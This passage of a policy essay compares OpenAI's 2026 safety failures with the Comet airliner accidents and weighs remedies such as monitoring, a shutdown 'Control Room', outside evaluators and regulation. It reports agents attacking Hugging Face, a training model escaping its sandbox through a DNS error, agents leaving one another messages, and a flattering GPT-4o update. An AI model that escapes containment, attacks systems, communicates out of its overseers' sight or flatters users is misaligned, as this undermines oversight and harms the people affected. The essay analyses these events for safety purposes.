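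OpenAI also monitors its agents much more closely. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI estimates, based on a replay of the recorded activity, that the new monitoring would have caught the July attack in time. A replay is an easy test, because the designers already knew what the agents had done.

The escape of 20 September is better evidence. OpenAI had spent the summer tightening its sandboxes but had left an error in the settings of its DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and a model in training used the error to get out. The monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The monitoring worked even though the isolation had failed, much as a fail-safe fuselage should survive a crack in one panel. OpenAI concluded from the July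 attack that it should not rely on sandboxes alone.

The company also changed how quickly it can act on an alert. It halted the training and evaluation of its strongest models for 11 days after the September escape. IT之家 reports that the company has since built a "Control Room", which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Research teams no longer have to build their own way of shutting a model down. Someone still has to give the order, and the staff on call in June decided against giving one.

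### Outside evaluators, accords and laws

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to study its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI said this met its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the four are good choices but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

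In Apollo's part of the work, six people will spend four months within OpenAI examining four claims, including that training did not encourage models to work against the company and that monitors would detect a model planning to do so. They will publish two reports, and OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The evaluators can therefore report far more freely on what a model did than on who knew about it and who decided to carry on.

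Evaluators like these might have noticed in the May training records that agents were leaving one another messages. They probably would not have stopped the July attack if they had to wait for a four-month study to finish, since the break-in came only two weeks after the June alert. They would probably have missed the fault in the GPT-4o update, because none of Apollo's claims is about flattery.

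OpenAI also wants mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and will support state laws until Congress acts, its head of global affairs writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a body for safety standards by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Common rules would address the problem that a cautious company may lose customers to a rival.

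A binding rule can still fail if it doesn't specify a good test. The 1948 British rules already required the chance of a disastrous fatigue failure to be "extremely remote". The FAA points out that the Comet broke this rule, though nobody knew it. The 1956 rule was more useful because it specified what manufacturers had to test and which cabin to use.

### The remedies compared

The table gives a judgment on whether each remedy would have prevented each event. The first three remedies are mainly technical and the last three mainly organizational.

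| Remedy | Comet off Elba | Comet near Naples | GPT-4o update | Attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test aimed at the fault | Very probably | Very probably | Probably | Perhaps, if agents had first tried to escape under supervision |
| Safer design or training | Yes, if somebody had seen the need | Yes, if somebody had seen the need | Yes, if somebody had seen the need | Perhaps |
| Monitoring in use | No, because the cracks were too hard to find | No, for the same reason | No, but it shortened the harm | Probably |
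| Safety case with a dissent report | Doubtful | Perhaps | Perhaps, if somebody had listed flattery | Probably, if it had covered tests |
| Outside evaluators | Doubtful | Perhaps | Doubtful | Perhaps |
| Stopping until somebody explains a warning | No, because the Calcutta loss had an official explanation | Yes | Perhaps, if the testers' unease had counted as a warning | Probably |

Technical remedies work much better for the Elba accident, while stopping flights is the surest remedy for Naples. The Hugging Face attack could have failed at several points, so a company that believed either explanation would probably have found a remedy that worked.

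### Can an organization do more than wait?

The comparison suggests that an organization can decide to wait for a test, but only technical work can produce one. The evidence from OpenAI mostly supports this. The company released the GPT-4o update when it had only its testers' doubts to go on, and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra when it had bad test scores. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that staff using a long-running model inside the company saw failures that its tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures and then restored limited access.

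There are two exceptions. Waiting can protect people even if no test ever follows, because a grounded Comet could not break up in flight. Some of the most useful information also requires no technical work. Before the restart of 7 July, OpenAI only had to bring together what different members of its staff already knew.

A stronger objection is that organizations also decide which technical work gets done. When the Air Registration Board demanded two airframes for testing, it was making manufacturers spend money to learn more. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026, while many of OpenAI's projects were still waiting for secure computers, the company moved its safety and alignment work to them first. It could have given priority to its next product instead.

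The objection is right about tests that people already know how to build. With the science of 1952, de Havilland could have pressurized a fresh cabin until it broke, and OpenAI could have tested for flattery in 2025. Money and a clear request would have been enough, but someone has to know what to ask for. The British government had sponsored research on fatigue in light alloys for years, and had increased it in the two or three years before the inquiry. That research did not lead anyone to test a complete cabin before the accidents, because hardly anyone suspected the cabin.

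Some problems may also be too hard to solve on request. David Robinson, who helped write OpenAI's framework before he left, mainly blames its culture of speed. In *The Atlantic* he argued that AI companies should run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. But People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports that he also called for "new science" to keep autonomous systems under control, which even a company with an excellent culture would need.

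OpenAI's latest proposal depends on science of this kind. InfoCom reported on 1 December that the company wants shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before a model crossed each limit. OpenAI suggests setting the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower figures being better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely next words.

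Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses the gains a model makes by reasoning in steps. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. The company wants the safeguards for the first limit to focus on whether people can monitor the model, but it has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve. If researchers can't reverse that, developers could comply only by staying below the limit, and OpenAI has not said who would enforce this.
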